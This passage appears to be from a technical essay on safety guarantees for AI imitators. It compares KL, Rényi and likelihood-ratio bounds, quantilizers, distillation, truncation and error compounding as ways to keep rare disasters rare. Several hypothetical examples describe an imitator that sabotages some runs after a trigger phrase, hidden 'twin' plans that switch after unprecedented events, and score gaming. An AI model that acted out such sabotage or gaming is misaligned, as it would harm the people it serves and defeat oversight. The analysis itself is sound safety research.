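A third policy identical to the imitator has zero KL from the imitator, and the human's KL from the imitator is 0.005, yet the third policy's KL from the human is infinite. Cohen and colleagues use this example to show that KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third while one is infinitely far from the other. The same problem applies to language models that developers first train to predict human text and then fine-tune with a penalty for moving away from the predictor. Prediction makes KL(human‖predictor) small,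 and the penalty makes KL(fine-tuned model‖predictor) small. Together they do not limit KL(fine-tuned model‖human), which is the reverse KL that a safety argument would need.

Minimising log loss reduces forward KL because the loss is averaged over the human's runs. If the human causes a disaster once in a billion runs, an imitator that causes it once in a thousand has an average log loss only 0.001 higher per run than a perfect copy. If the imitator instead gives a probability of one in a thousand to something the human does half the time, its average log loss rises by 2.76, or about 2,800 times as much. Log loss therefore penalises an imitator far more for failing to predict what people commonly do than for occasionally doing what people almost never do.

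Training on reverse KL instead would require running the imitator and finding how probable each of its actions would have been for the human. Developers can do this when the reference is another computer model, because they can read its probabilities. A person such as the travel agency employee can't supply these probabilities. Estimating them with a second model trained on her recorded choices would bring back the original problem, since that model would also be close to her only in the forward direction.

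### How the bounds compare

Reverse KL has little advantage over forward KL if the aim is to keep the imitator's disaster rate within twice the human's. Setting q = 2p in each inequality gives the largest ε that guarantees this, which is 0.31p for forward KL, 0.39p for reverse KL, p for total variation and 0.17p for squared Hellinger distance. For p = 10⁻⁹, the reverse KL bound must be at most 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

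The table gives the largest q that each guarantee allows when ε is 0.01, from the exact inequalities.

| Human's rate p | Total variation | Squared Hellinger | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.0110 | 0.0172 | 0.0135 | 0.0082 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0100 | 0.0102 | 0.00996 | 0.0016 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0100 | 0.00998 | 0.00995 | 0.00079 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0100 | 0.00998 | 0.00995 | 0.00052 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.0100 | 0.00998 | 0.00995 | 0.000046 |
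| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.00998 | 0.00995 | 0 |

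## Bounds on the likelihood ratio keep rare events rare

None of the divergences so far makes q shrink in proportion to p. Comparing the imitator with the human run by run shows why. The likelihood ratio r(τ) = Q(τ)/P(τ) is how many times likelier a run is from the imitator than from the human. If the imitator never does anything that is impossible for the human, then

q = Σ over runs in A of P(τ) r(τ) = p × (average of r over the human's disaster runs)

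If no run has a likelihood ratio above c, then q ≤ c·p for every event. The converse also holds, since a single run is itself an event.

Total variation and KL are computed from averages to which a huge ratio on rare runs adds little. Suppose p = 10⁻⁹ and the disaster runs have a ratio r of ten million, so that q = 0.01. When we average over the human's behaviour, these runs add only 0.01 to the average of r, the scale on which total variation is measured, and 0.16 to the average of r ln r, which equals the reverse KL. But they add 100,000 to the average of r². A bound on the average of a higher power of r, such as r², can therefore rule out imitators that bounds on total variation or KL would allow.

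### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared distance of the ratio from 1:

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ P(τ) [r(τ) − 1]²

The data-processing inequality holds here too, so the two-coin method still works. Heads contributes (q − p)²/p and tails contributes (q − p)²/(1 − p), which add up to (q − p)²/[p(1 − p)]. If χ² is at most ε, then

q ≤ p + √(εp(1 − p))

With ε = 0.01 and p = 10⁻⁹, the ceiling on q is 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 250 times lower than the reverse KL ceiling but still about 3,200 times the human's rate. When p is much smaller than ε, the ceiling is roughly √(εp), so making a disaster a hundred times rarer for the human lowers the ceiling only tenfold. Keeping q at or below 2p again requires ε to be at most about p.

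### Rényi divergence

Rényi divergences use a power a of the ratio, called the order, which can be any number above 1:

D(Q‖P) at order a = [1/(a − 1)] × ln Σ P(τ) r(τ)^a

At order 2 this is ln(1 + χ²), and as a approaches 1 it becomes reverse KL. For two coins, heads contributes q^a × p^(1 − a) to the sum. The contribution from tails is never negative, so if the divergence is at most D, then q^a × p^(1 − a) ≤ e^((a − 1)D). Taking the a-th root gives

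q ≤ (e^D × p)^((a − 1)/a)

Mironov calls this probability preservation and uses it to tell people how much more likely a "bad outcome" can become if they add their record to a database.

At order 10 the exponent is 0.9. With D = 0.01 and a human rate of p = 10⁻⁹, the formula gives a ceiling of 8.0 × 10⁻⁹, or eight times the human's rate. Including the term for the event not happening lowers the ceiling to 6.3 × 10⁻⁹. If p falls a thousandfold, the ceiling falls about 500-fold.

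In defining the Rényi divergence, Birrell and colleagues divide by a(a − 1) instead of a − 1, so at order 10 their value is one tenth as large for the same pair of distributions.

### Order infinity

As the order grows, the largest ratio dominates the sum. At order infinity, the Rényi divergence is simply the largest value of ln r over all runs, and the bound is fully multiplicative:

q ≤ e^D × p

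With D = 0.01, the ceiling is 1.01 × 10⁻⁹. The original form of differential privacy, without the additive term δ, bounds the likelihood ratio in both directions. The table repeats the reverse KL column from the previous section and adds the three new measures, again computed from the exact inequalities with a guarantee of 0.01.

| Human's rate p | Reverse KL | Chi-squared | Rényi, order 10 | Order infinity |
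|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.0082 | 0.0042 | 0.0016 | 0.00101 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0016 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻¹² | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.01 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵¹ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 1.01 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

For p = 10⁻⁹, guaranteeing that q is at most twice p requires a bound of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the reverse KL or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ on the Rényi divergence of order 10. At order infinity, a bound of 0.69 is enough for any p. Even a loose bound of 5 is useful there, since it limits q to 148 times p.

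This comparison favors the higher orders, because the Rényi divergence between two distributions never falls as the order rises. A value of 0.01 at order infinity is therefore a much stronger requirement than 0.01 at order 2. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound that uses whichever of all the orders gives the lowest ceiling for the event in question.

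For example, suppose a driver's steering corrections follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the imitator's follow the same distribution shifted 0.1 to the left. The disaster is a swerve of about six standard deviations to the left, which has probability 10⁻⁹ when the human drives and 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ when the imitator does. At order a, the Rényi divergence is 0.005a, which is 0.01 at order 2. Probability preservation then gives a ceiling on the imitator's rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ at order 2, 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ at order 10 and 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ at order 64. By order 1,000 the ceiling has risen again to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, and at order infinity there is no bound, because the ratio grows without limit as the swerve gets larger. Birrell and colleagues call a hard cap on the ratio "an untenable restriction in many cases" for the same reason. A cap requires the imitator's extreme behaviour to become rare at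 least as fast as the human's.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer has a built-in cap on the likelihood ratio. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to a system that always takes the highest-scoring action, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It then ranks the actions by score and samples at random from the top fraction f of the distribution.

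Suppose the task is to make money on the stock market, and one in a billion of a human trader's possible trades would cause a crash and earn a fortune. A system that maximises profit would choose one of those trades every time. A quantilizer with f = 0.01 samples from the most profitable 1% of the distribution, so each trade in that group becomes a hundred times as likely as it was for the human, and the probability of a crash is 10⁻⁷.

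The proof of the general bound is short. Inside the top fraction, the quantilizer divides each action's trusted probability by f, and outside it the probability is zero. At the boundary it may keep only part of an action's probability. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works through this case and shows that no action's probability can exceed its trusted probability divided by f. Adding up the actions that lead to the disaster gives

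q ≤ p/f

This is an order-infinity bound with D = ln(1/f), or 4.6 when f = 0.01. The imitator's expected loss is also at most 1/f times the human's, however bad the worst case is. For the airliner with 132 people aboard, f = 0.01 would allow at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ expected deaths per flight from deliberate crashes, compared with up to 1.32 under a total variation bound of 0.01.

According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on costs has a higher expected score. The limit has to hold for every possible cost function, so it caps the ratio for every action at 1/f. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that cap by giving the highest-scoring actions their maximum probability until the total reaches 1. Carey restates another of Taylor's results, that if a strategy gives any probability to an action the human never takes, its guaranteed performance has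 no lower limit, because that action could be arbitrarily bad.

The cap applies to one decision, so the factors multiply when a system quantilizes many decisions separately. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by assuming that costs are independent.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee holds only relative to the distribution the system samples from. Suppose an imitator within a total variation distance of 0.01 from the human replaces the human. The imitator could cause a disaster in 1% of runs, and those runs might be the top-scoring 1%. A quantilizer with f = 0.01 built on that imitator could then cause a disaster every time.

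Carey tested quantilizers that learned from recordings in three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. In a pinball game, for example, a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better at the real goal than systems trained only to maximise the score. But in pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the theory, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Carey suggests that the guarantee might fail in practice because the learners had only samples of human play, not the full human distribution, and because they only approximated quantilizers.

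### Recordings don't contain the denominator

Capping Q(τ)/P(τ) requires knowing that P(τ) is not too small for any run the imitator might produce. Recordings of a person can show this for common actions. If she faces the same choice 1,000 times and picks one option 300 times, its probability is about 0.3. If she never picks a second option, its probability could be 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁹ or zero. For an imitator that gives the second option a probability of 10⁻⁴, the ratio would be 1, 100,000 or infinity, and the recordings are almost equally likely in all three cases. Asking her wouldn't help, because she can't tell whether she would choose the option once in a million times or once in a billion.

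Some imitation theorems assume a bound on a likelihood ratio, but often in the opposite direction. An earlier theorem about forward KL assumes that P(τ)/Q(τ) is bounded, so that every candidate imitator gives reasonable probability to whatever the demonstrator does. This prevents the imitator from neglecting human behaviour, but it doesn't stop the imitator from causing disasters that the human would not.

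### Copying a model instead of a person

In distillation, engineers train a student model, usually a smaller one, to copy a teacher model. The teacher computes a probability for every possible next action, so the engineers can calculate the exact ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's for any run. They could also cap the student's probability for each action at, say, 1.1 times the teacher's.

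*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) analyses how much data a student needs to get close to its teacher in reverse KL. At each step, the teacher gives either its probabilities for all the available actions (full feedback) or only the probability of the action taken (action feedback). The analysis covers runs generated by the student (online learning) and by the teacher (offline learning), and it doesn't assume that any of the candidate students matches the teacher exactly.

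For action feedback, they assume that every candidate student satisfies

Q(τ) ≤ e^B × P(τ)

for every run that the environment can produce, where B is a constant greater than 1. This is an order-infinity bound, with the teacher in place of the human. Their offline result for action feedback is that, after n runs and with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen student has a reverse KL of at most a constant times

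B × [reverse KL of the best candidate + log(|Π|/δ)/n]

With full feedback, both online and offline learning achieve the same form of guarantee under a weaker assumption. This assumption limits how much a few extreme runs can contribute to the average reverse KL.

Online learning with action feedback can require far more runs. The student learns the teacher's probability for actions it tries, but it may never try the actions the teacher is likely to take, which appear in runs the teacher generates. The extra data needed depends on the smallest of three numbers: the number of actions, the number of candidates and e^B. With 50,000 actions, a million candidates and B = 10, the smallest is e^B, about 22,000. After a logarithmic correction, the student could need about 2,000 times as many runs, up to constant factors.

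Training can use the teacher's probabilities and still choose a bad student. Liu and colleagues construct a case with one nearly perfect student and one bad one. The bad student often reaches a state where the good one would perform poorly, although the good one almost never gets there. Common training objectives count that state against the good student, so training can keep selecting the bad one indefinitely. Liu and colleagues fix this with an online method that gives less weight to states a candidate student would rarely reach.

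The ratio assumption also connects these results to ordinary imitation. Under this assumption, reverse KL is at most a constant times B times the squared Hellinger distance, which learners can bound using recordings alone. A cap on the ratio therefore turns the usual guarantee into a bound on reverse KL, the direction needed for a safety argument.

For a rare disaster, however, the cap matters more than the learning result. If the teacher's rate is 10⁻⁹ and B = 5, the cap alone limits the imitator's rate to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. A reverse KL of 0.01 doesn't lower that limit, because by itself it would allow a rate of 7.9 × 10⁻⁴. With these numbers, the cap is tighter whenever B is below 13.6. Liu and colleagues assume the cap instead of proving that training produces it, and they point out that B may grow with the length of the run, since ratios multiply from step to step.

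The teacher's own disaster rate also has to be low. If the teacher is a program that people have good reason to consider safe, a student with a small B is nearly as safe. But if the teacher is itself an imitator of humans, within a total variation distance of 0.01 from them, its disaster rate could be as high as 1%. A student with B = 1 could then cause disasters in 2.7% of runs.

### Dropping unlikely actions

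When no ratio bound is available, engineers can use the imitator's own probabilities as a substitute. At each step, the system discards every action whose probability is below some threshold and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Text-generation software often has a setting like this, mainly to improve the quality of the text.

Suppose a human would take a fatal action with probability 10⁻⁹, while the imitator gives it 10⁻⁴. If truncation discards every action with a probability below 0.1%, the system never takes it. Log loss hardly penalises such small excesses, so truncation corrects an error that training would largely miss. It also has little effect on the remaining actions. If the discarded actions have a total probability of 2%, each remaining action becomes 1/0.98, or about 1.02, times as likely at that step. In effect, truncation is a quantilizer that uses the imitator's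 probabilities as the score.

If the travel agency employee chooses evenly among 2,000 restaurants, each has a probability of 0.05%, and a fixed threshold of 0.1% would discard them all. A better rule keeps the most likely actions until they account for 99% of the total probability. Truncation also removes unusual but valuable choices. It doesn't remove actions that are rare only because the situation is rare, since the threshold applies to probabilities given the history. For example, landing on a river may be very unlikely on an average flight but quite likely after both engines fail.

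Any reasonable threshold on the probability of each step can let a disaster through if every step is fairly likely given the steps before it. If an imitator gives each word of a 20-word harmful message a probability of 30% given the words before it, the whole message has a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but no single word is unlikely enough to discard.

Truncation also fails if the imitator gives a high probability to something the human would almost never do. Suppose the imitator that sabotages 1% of its runs always opens those runs with a phrase that the human uses in 1% of runs. The imitator uses the phrase in about 2% of runs, so truncation at a 0.1% threshold does not remove it. About half of the runs that open with the phrase are sabotage, so the fatal action has a probability of about 50% when the time comes for it. Truncation does not remove that action either, and the disaster rate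 is still 1%.

An imitator's probabilities are most likely to be wrong in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised imitator that weighs every possible program for the human's behaviour and favours short ones. Each program has a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then follows a different plan. Both fit the recordings equally well, because the event has never happened. If switching plans takes 20 extra bits of code, the twins keep at least about a millionth of the total weight, even if the human would never follow that plan. More recordings don't reduce this share until they include the event.

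A 0.1% threshold corresponds to about ten bits, which is very little code, so truncation should remove many of these plans. But several plans may include the same action, and then their shares add up. Simpler plans also have larger shares. The threshold would work reliably only if the imitator's probability were low wherever the human's is close to zero, including in situations that nobody has recorded.

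## How per-step errors add up over a long horizon

The bounds so far start from a distance ε between whole runs, but engineers usually know how well the imitator predicts a single action given the same history as the human. A long flight or a day of office work contains thousands of actions, so negligible per-step errors can add up to a large distance. How quickly the distance grows depends on the distance measure and on whether the per-step error stays the same as runs get longer.

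### From one action to a whole run

KL has an exact rule. The environment's factors cancel, so the log ratio of a run splits into one term per action:

ln [P(τ)/Q(τ)] = Σ over steps t of ln [human's probability of action t / imitator's probability of action t]

Both probabilities are conditional on the same history. Averaging over the human's runs gives the chain rule for KL:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ over steps t of [KL between the two action distributions at step t, averaged over the human's histories]

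Liu and colleagues use the version for reverse KL, which averages over the histories the imitator produces. A forward KL of 10⁻⁶ per step adds up to exactly 0.1 over 100,000 steps. The imitator's early mistakes can't increase this total, because forward KL averages over the human's histories, which don't contain them.

Total variation has no exact rule, but coupling gives an upper limit. Run the human and the imitator side by side, and let the environment respond identically for as long as both have done the same things. Until they first disagree, they face the same history, so a single random draw can settle both choices and make them differ with probability equal to the total variation at that step. After the first disagreement, the runs can go anywhere. Runs with no disagreement are identical, so the total variation between whole runs is at most the probability of a disagreement. This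 gives

TV(P, Q) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

where each term is the total variation at one step, averaged over the human's histories.

An error of 10⁻⁶ on each of 100,000 steps sums to 0.1. If the error is the same for every history, the exact probability of a disagreement is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 9.5%. An imitator that hands control to the saboteur with probability 10⁻⁶ at each step, and never takes it back, therefore sabotages about 9.5% of its runs. Its per-step error would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴ to keep its disaster rate within twice a human rate of 10⁻⁹ per run.

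*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of the same form for robots. The teacher sees the full state of a simulator, while the student sees only camera images. The distance between the teacher's runs and the student's is at most a sum over steps, where each step adds twice the uncertainty about the state that remains given the images, plus the error in the student's estimate of the state.

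The sum of per-step errors can greatly overstate the total distance when the errors concern common actions. Suppose the human flips a fair coin 100 times and the imitator's coin lands heads 51% of the time. The per-step errors of 0.01 add up to 1, which is a useless bound because total variation can't exceed 1. The actual total variation between the two sets of 100 flips is only about 0.08. The KL per flip is 0.0002, so the chain rule gives 0.02 for the whole run, and Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation at 0.1. For sabotage, however, the per-step KL is about equal to the per-step total variation, so both grow in proportion to the number of steps.

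### Ratios multiply

If the imitator is never more than e^G times as likely as the human to take any action, whatever the history, then it is never more than e^(TG) times as likely to produce any run of T steps. With G = 0.001, the imitator can be at most about 0.1% more likely to take a given action at each step, but up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to produce a given run of 10,000 steps. If the human has a 10⁻⁹ probability of causing a disaster during such a run, the bound on the imitator's probability is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the human's probability stays at 10⁻⁹ for longer runs, the bound reaches 1 at about 20,700 steps.

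An imitator can reach this factor by dropping a good habit. Suppose an operator has a 0.1% chance of checking her instruments at each step, and a certain disaster can happen only in a run of 10,000 steps without a check. She goes that long without checking in about one run in 22,000. An imitator that never checks goes that long in every run, although at each step it is only 1.001 times as likely as she is to skip the check.

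Log loss would expose this error, because the recordings contain about ten checks per run and the imitator gives each one zero probability. So suppose the cap holds in both directions, meaning the human is also never more than e^G times as likely as the imitator to take an action. The log ratio at each step then lies between −0.001 and 0.001, and over a long run the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. A standard result from differential privacy limits the Rényi divergence of order a to aG²/2 per step, or 0.005a over 10,000 steps. The earlier example of a driver's steering corrections had the same divergence, so the ceiling is again 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ rather than 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. A two-sided cap on every step is a very strong guarantee, but recordings alone cannot establish it.

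### The chance of a departure and its cost

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied the total cost of an imitator's mistakes rather than the chance of making one. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the imitator picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the human gets into. Then its expected cost over T steps exceeds the human's by at most T²ε, and in some problems the excess does grow with the square of T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate this result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

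*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally explains why the total loss can grow with the square of the horizon T. If the imitator errs with probability ε at each step, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). An imitator that cannot recover then incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can ruin.

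The table shows both quantities for a per-step error of 10⁻⁶. The last two columns give the average number of steps the imitator spends off course.

| Steps in a run | Chance of any departure | Steps off course, no recovery | Steps off course, recovery after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 50 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4,840 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 368,000 | 10 |

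At 100,000 steps, T²ε is 10,000. The third column has about half that number because the average departure comes about halfway through the run.

For a catastrophe, the second column is the relevant one. Because a disaster happens once, later steps add nothing to its probability, so the imitator's probability of causing one is at most p + Tε, with no T² term. People who cite the quadratic result as a reason to fear disasters overstate the effect of the horizon. The linear bound is still worrying when p is 10⁻⁹, because Tε can be much larger than p.

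The last two columns differ because of how well the human can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues define u as the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the human takes over immediately afterwards. The imitator's excess cost is at most uTε. If the human can recover within a few steps, u is small, but otherwise it can be as large as T, which gives the quadratic bound again.

The result requires the error ε to be small in the situations the imitator gets into, including those that follow its own mistakes. Training on recordings of the human doesn't ensure this. Ross and colleagues designed an online method, DAgger, to meet the requirement. The current imitator acts, the human labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far. They tested it on a racing game, Super Mario and handwriting recognition.

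The same formula works for disasters if the cost is 1 when the disaster happens and 0 otherwise. Then u is the largest increase in the probability of disaster that one wrong action can cause with the human in control from the next step on, and

q ≤ p + uTε

A pilot can correct a brief nose-down input at cruising altitude, but not at fifty metres. If no single wrong action raised the risk by more than u = 0.001, then for Tε = 0.1 the ceiling on q would fall from about 0.1 to 10⁻⁴. But u is a worst case over every action in every situation the imitator reaches, so one action that makes catastrophe certain sets it to 1. Training the imitator to recover limits the harm from ordinary mistakes, but doesn't help when a single action is itself the disaster.

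### Why cloning need not get worse with length

A fixed per-step error makes a departure almost certain in a long enough run. Foster and colleagues showed that behaviour cloning's per-step error doesn't have to stay fixed as runs get longer. Their bound on the squared Hellinger distance, 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n, does not contain T, so the 3,700 recordings in the earlier example are enough whether each run has a hundred steps or a hundred thousand.

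This is consistent with errors adding up over a run, because the evidence of those errors adds up in the recordings too. Suppose a learner has to decide whether a demonstrator's coin lands heads 50% or 51% of the time. It needs thousands of recordings if each contains one flip, but only a handful if each contains 10,000. Log loss adds up the evidence over the whole recording, so a per-step difference large enough to matter over a run can also be detected in the data. The learner's per-step error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the horizon.

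Earlier proofs lost this advantage because they tracked the share of wrong actions, averaged over steps. A share of 1% could mean one wrong action in every hundred-step run, or one run in a hundred that is wrong from beginning to end. Foster and colleagues instead track the probability that a run contains at least one disagreement. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, this probability is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance. It is the same whether the human or the imitator is in control, since both see the same history until they first differ. The proof therefore avoids the factor of T that older proofs pick up when they switch from the human's situations to the imitator's.

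The imitator's lost reward is therefore at most 4R times the squared Hellinger distance, where R is the largest total reward in a run. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals the horizon T, and the bound grows linearly with T rather than quadratically. If the reward only records whether a single disaster occurs, R is 1 and the bound has no factor of T.

Learning is generally slower when demonstrators vary their choices. Up to constants, total variation is at most the squared Hellinger distance for a deterministic demonstrator, but only at most its square root for others (Cao and Xie, 2026, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*). This penalty is small for rare disasters. The extra term in Foster and colleagues' bound is √(6σ²h), where h is the squared Hellinger distance and σ² is at most the variance of the human's total reward. If that reward depends only on whether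 a disaster with p = 10⁻⁹ occurs, the variance is about 10⁻⁹ and the term is 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ when h = 0.01. The rest of the bound is roughly proportional to h, so the ceiling on q stays near the 1% that squared Hellinger distance already allowed. Removing the horizon from the bound stops that ceiling from rising with the length of the run, but does not lower it.

The theorem's bound can still grow with the horizon T through ln|Π|. Transformers, the neural networks behind language models, apply the same parameters at every step, so the number of candidate policies need not grow with the length of the run. If the learner instead chose a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| would be proportional to T, and DAgger could do better than cloning. Foster and colleagues prove that when parameters are shared across steps, no online method can do better than cloning without further assumptions.

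The prediction was also tested by varying the length of the task. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall relative to its demonstrator, which was also a trained system, did not grow with the horizon, and in the game it shrank slightly. Results from small language-generation experiments were less clear-cut but mostly agreed. These experiments measured average reward, so they are evidence about ordinary performance and not about rare disasters.

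### When no candidate matches the human

The theorem's other main assumption is realizability. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption matters. Without it, even if one candidate is very close to the human, minimizing log loss may select another whose squared Hellinger distance from the human is larger by a factor proportional to T.

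Suppose runs last 100,000 steps and the learner has only two candidates. The first copies the human perfectly except in the one run in a million that starts in an unusual situation, where it gives each of the human's actions a tenth of the correct probability. Its forward KL is 10⁻⁶ × 100,000 × ln 10, or 0.23. The second copies the human perfectly except that it sabotages 10% of its runs, and its forward KL is only 0.105. Given enough recordings, log loss selects the second candidate, even though its squared Hellinger distance from the human is 0.10 and the first candidate's is about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

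The penalty on the first candidate comes from 100,000 consecutive bad predictions in a single run, and a longer run would increase it. But squared Hellinger distance counts that run only once. A real learner has far more than two candidates and would usually find one better than both, so the failure in this example is possible but not likely.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the growth with T is close to unavoidable for methods that choose the policy for each step in turn, without looking ahead. Any such method can end up with an error larger than the best candidate's by a factor proportional to T. They acknowledge that the best candidate in their proof has a squared Hellinger distance of only 2^(−T), so the result doesn't show how large the effect is when the best candidate is imperfect by a realistic amount.

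A different method avoids the growth by comparing candidates in pairs over whole runs. Its score stays bounded however badly a candidate predicts one run, so a rare run cannot dominate, and the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best possible. But the method requires searching for the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, using a score that contains a product of T ratios. Rohatgi and colleagues consider this impractical. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor even for a simple class of models. When the learner has access to the demonstrator's probabilities, as in distillation, mixing a little of the demonstrator into each candidate during training removes the worst failures, though the factor of T remains.

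### Continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value, so an imitator almost never picks exactly the same one as the human. If the human always turns the wheel by 3 degrees and the imitator by 3.001, the total variation between them is 1, its maximum, from the first step. The bounds above then guarantee nothing, and the outcome depends on how quickly a small physical deviation grows. A deviation that grows by 1% per step would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps.

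Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon even in systems where the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially, with or without the demonstrator in control. They assume that the demonstrator is smooth (similar situations lead to similar actions) and deterministic. For some tasks in such systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from the recordings has an error in use that is exponentially larger, as a function of the horizon, than the smallest error achievable on the demonstrator's own runs.

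The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't show which system is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not match the recordings. Any smooth imitator that matches them destabilises one of the two systems.

Several changes avoid the result. The imitator can commit to a sequence of actions before looking again, which roboticists call action chunking. It can also use a more complicated form of randomness, as diffusion policies do when they generate actions by gradually removing noise. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain cloning works if the recordings cover a wide enough spread of situations. In their simulation of a difficult system, plain cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and chunking improved it further. Taking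 random actions and taking no action both produced larger errors at first, but those errors didn't accumulate, and both approaches eventually did better than every learned policy. If the system is already unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in every case.

Cao and Xie analyse a common workaround, which is to round each continuous action to one of a finite list of values so that the imitator can predict it like a word. The rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy's probabilities change gradually from one situation to the next. Rounding that looks accurate on the recordings can still fail if it breaks the second condition. Evenly spaced bins are less prone to this than rounding schemes learned from data.

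### Measuring how errors spread

Robotics researchers have recently begun to measure error growth instead of assuming it. In the preprint *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026), an independent researcher, injected small errors into robot actions in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and tracked whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. The measurement was inconclusive in most states, and few states clearly shrank the error. Where the result was clear, growth was more common than shrinkage. Letting the robot look again and replan rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage.

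In recorded human demonstrations of a simple lifting task, deviations grew exponentially at a median rate of 0.015 per step over 24 steps, or about 43% in total. At that rate, a deviation would become more than three million times larger over 1,000 steps. But Goyal found that most of the growth comes early, so growth over a few dozen steps is weak evidence of exponential growth over a whole task, and extrapolating from it can greatly overestimate the long-run effect.

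Some failures that look like compounding errors have another cause. Many robots carry out several actions before they look again, and researchers often say this helps because errors have fewer chances to accumulate. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in four simulated and two real tasks. Its robots saw only the last two observations, whereas human demonstrators also rely on memory. When the human demonstrators were replaced with programs that react only to the current state, the simulated robots did best by looking again after every action. In a furniture-assembly task, this change mattered much more than expert corrections aimed at compounding errors. Giving the robots a longer memory also removed the benefit of acting without looking. In the terms of the theory, a robot with so little memory cannot represent the human's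 policy, so realizability fails before any error has had time to spread.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports that accumulated errors in text generated by language models grew roughly with the square of the text's length, as Ross and Bagnell's result allows. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that two small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, misjudged the probability of long sentences by more than the sentence length times the average error per token (a word or part of a word). A sentence's log probability is exactly the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the excess suggests that the individual tokens in long sentences were harder to predict. Neither result shows how much errors accumulate in current models, which are far larger and have had much more training.

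### Are long texts doomed?

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2023 that accumulating errors set a fundamental limit on language models. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) summarises the argument, a model with a 1% chance of error on each token gets through 100 tokens without an error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and this probability falls exponentially towards zero as the text gets longer. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) makes a similar case, on the grounds that a model cannot take back an early error and that gaps in log probability accumulate with each token.

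The arithmetic is the same as in the first-disagreement argument, with ε = 0.01. It gives the chance of an error-free text, assuming the error rate doesn't depend on the length of the texts the model learned from. Foster and colleagues' result removes that assumption for well-specified models, since longer training texts reduce the per-step error. Rohatgi and colleagues' result partly restores it for models that can't represent human writing exactly.

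The argument also assumes that a single error ruins the text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a looser definition of success, in which an output is acceptable if its distance from a reference is within some tolerance. For computer code, the distance could be the number of failed tests. A text can then depart from the reference in many places and still succeed.

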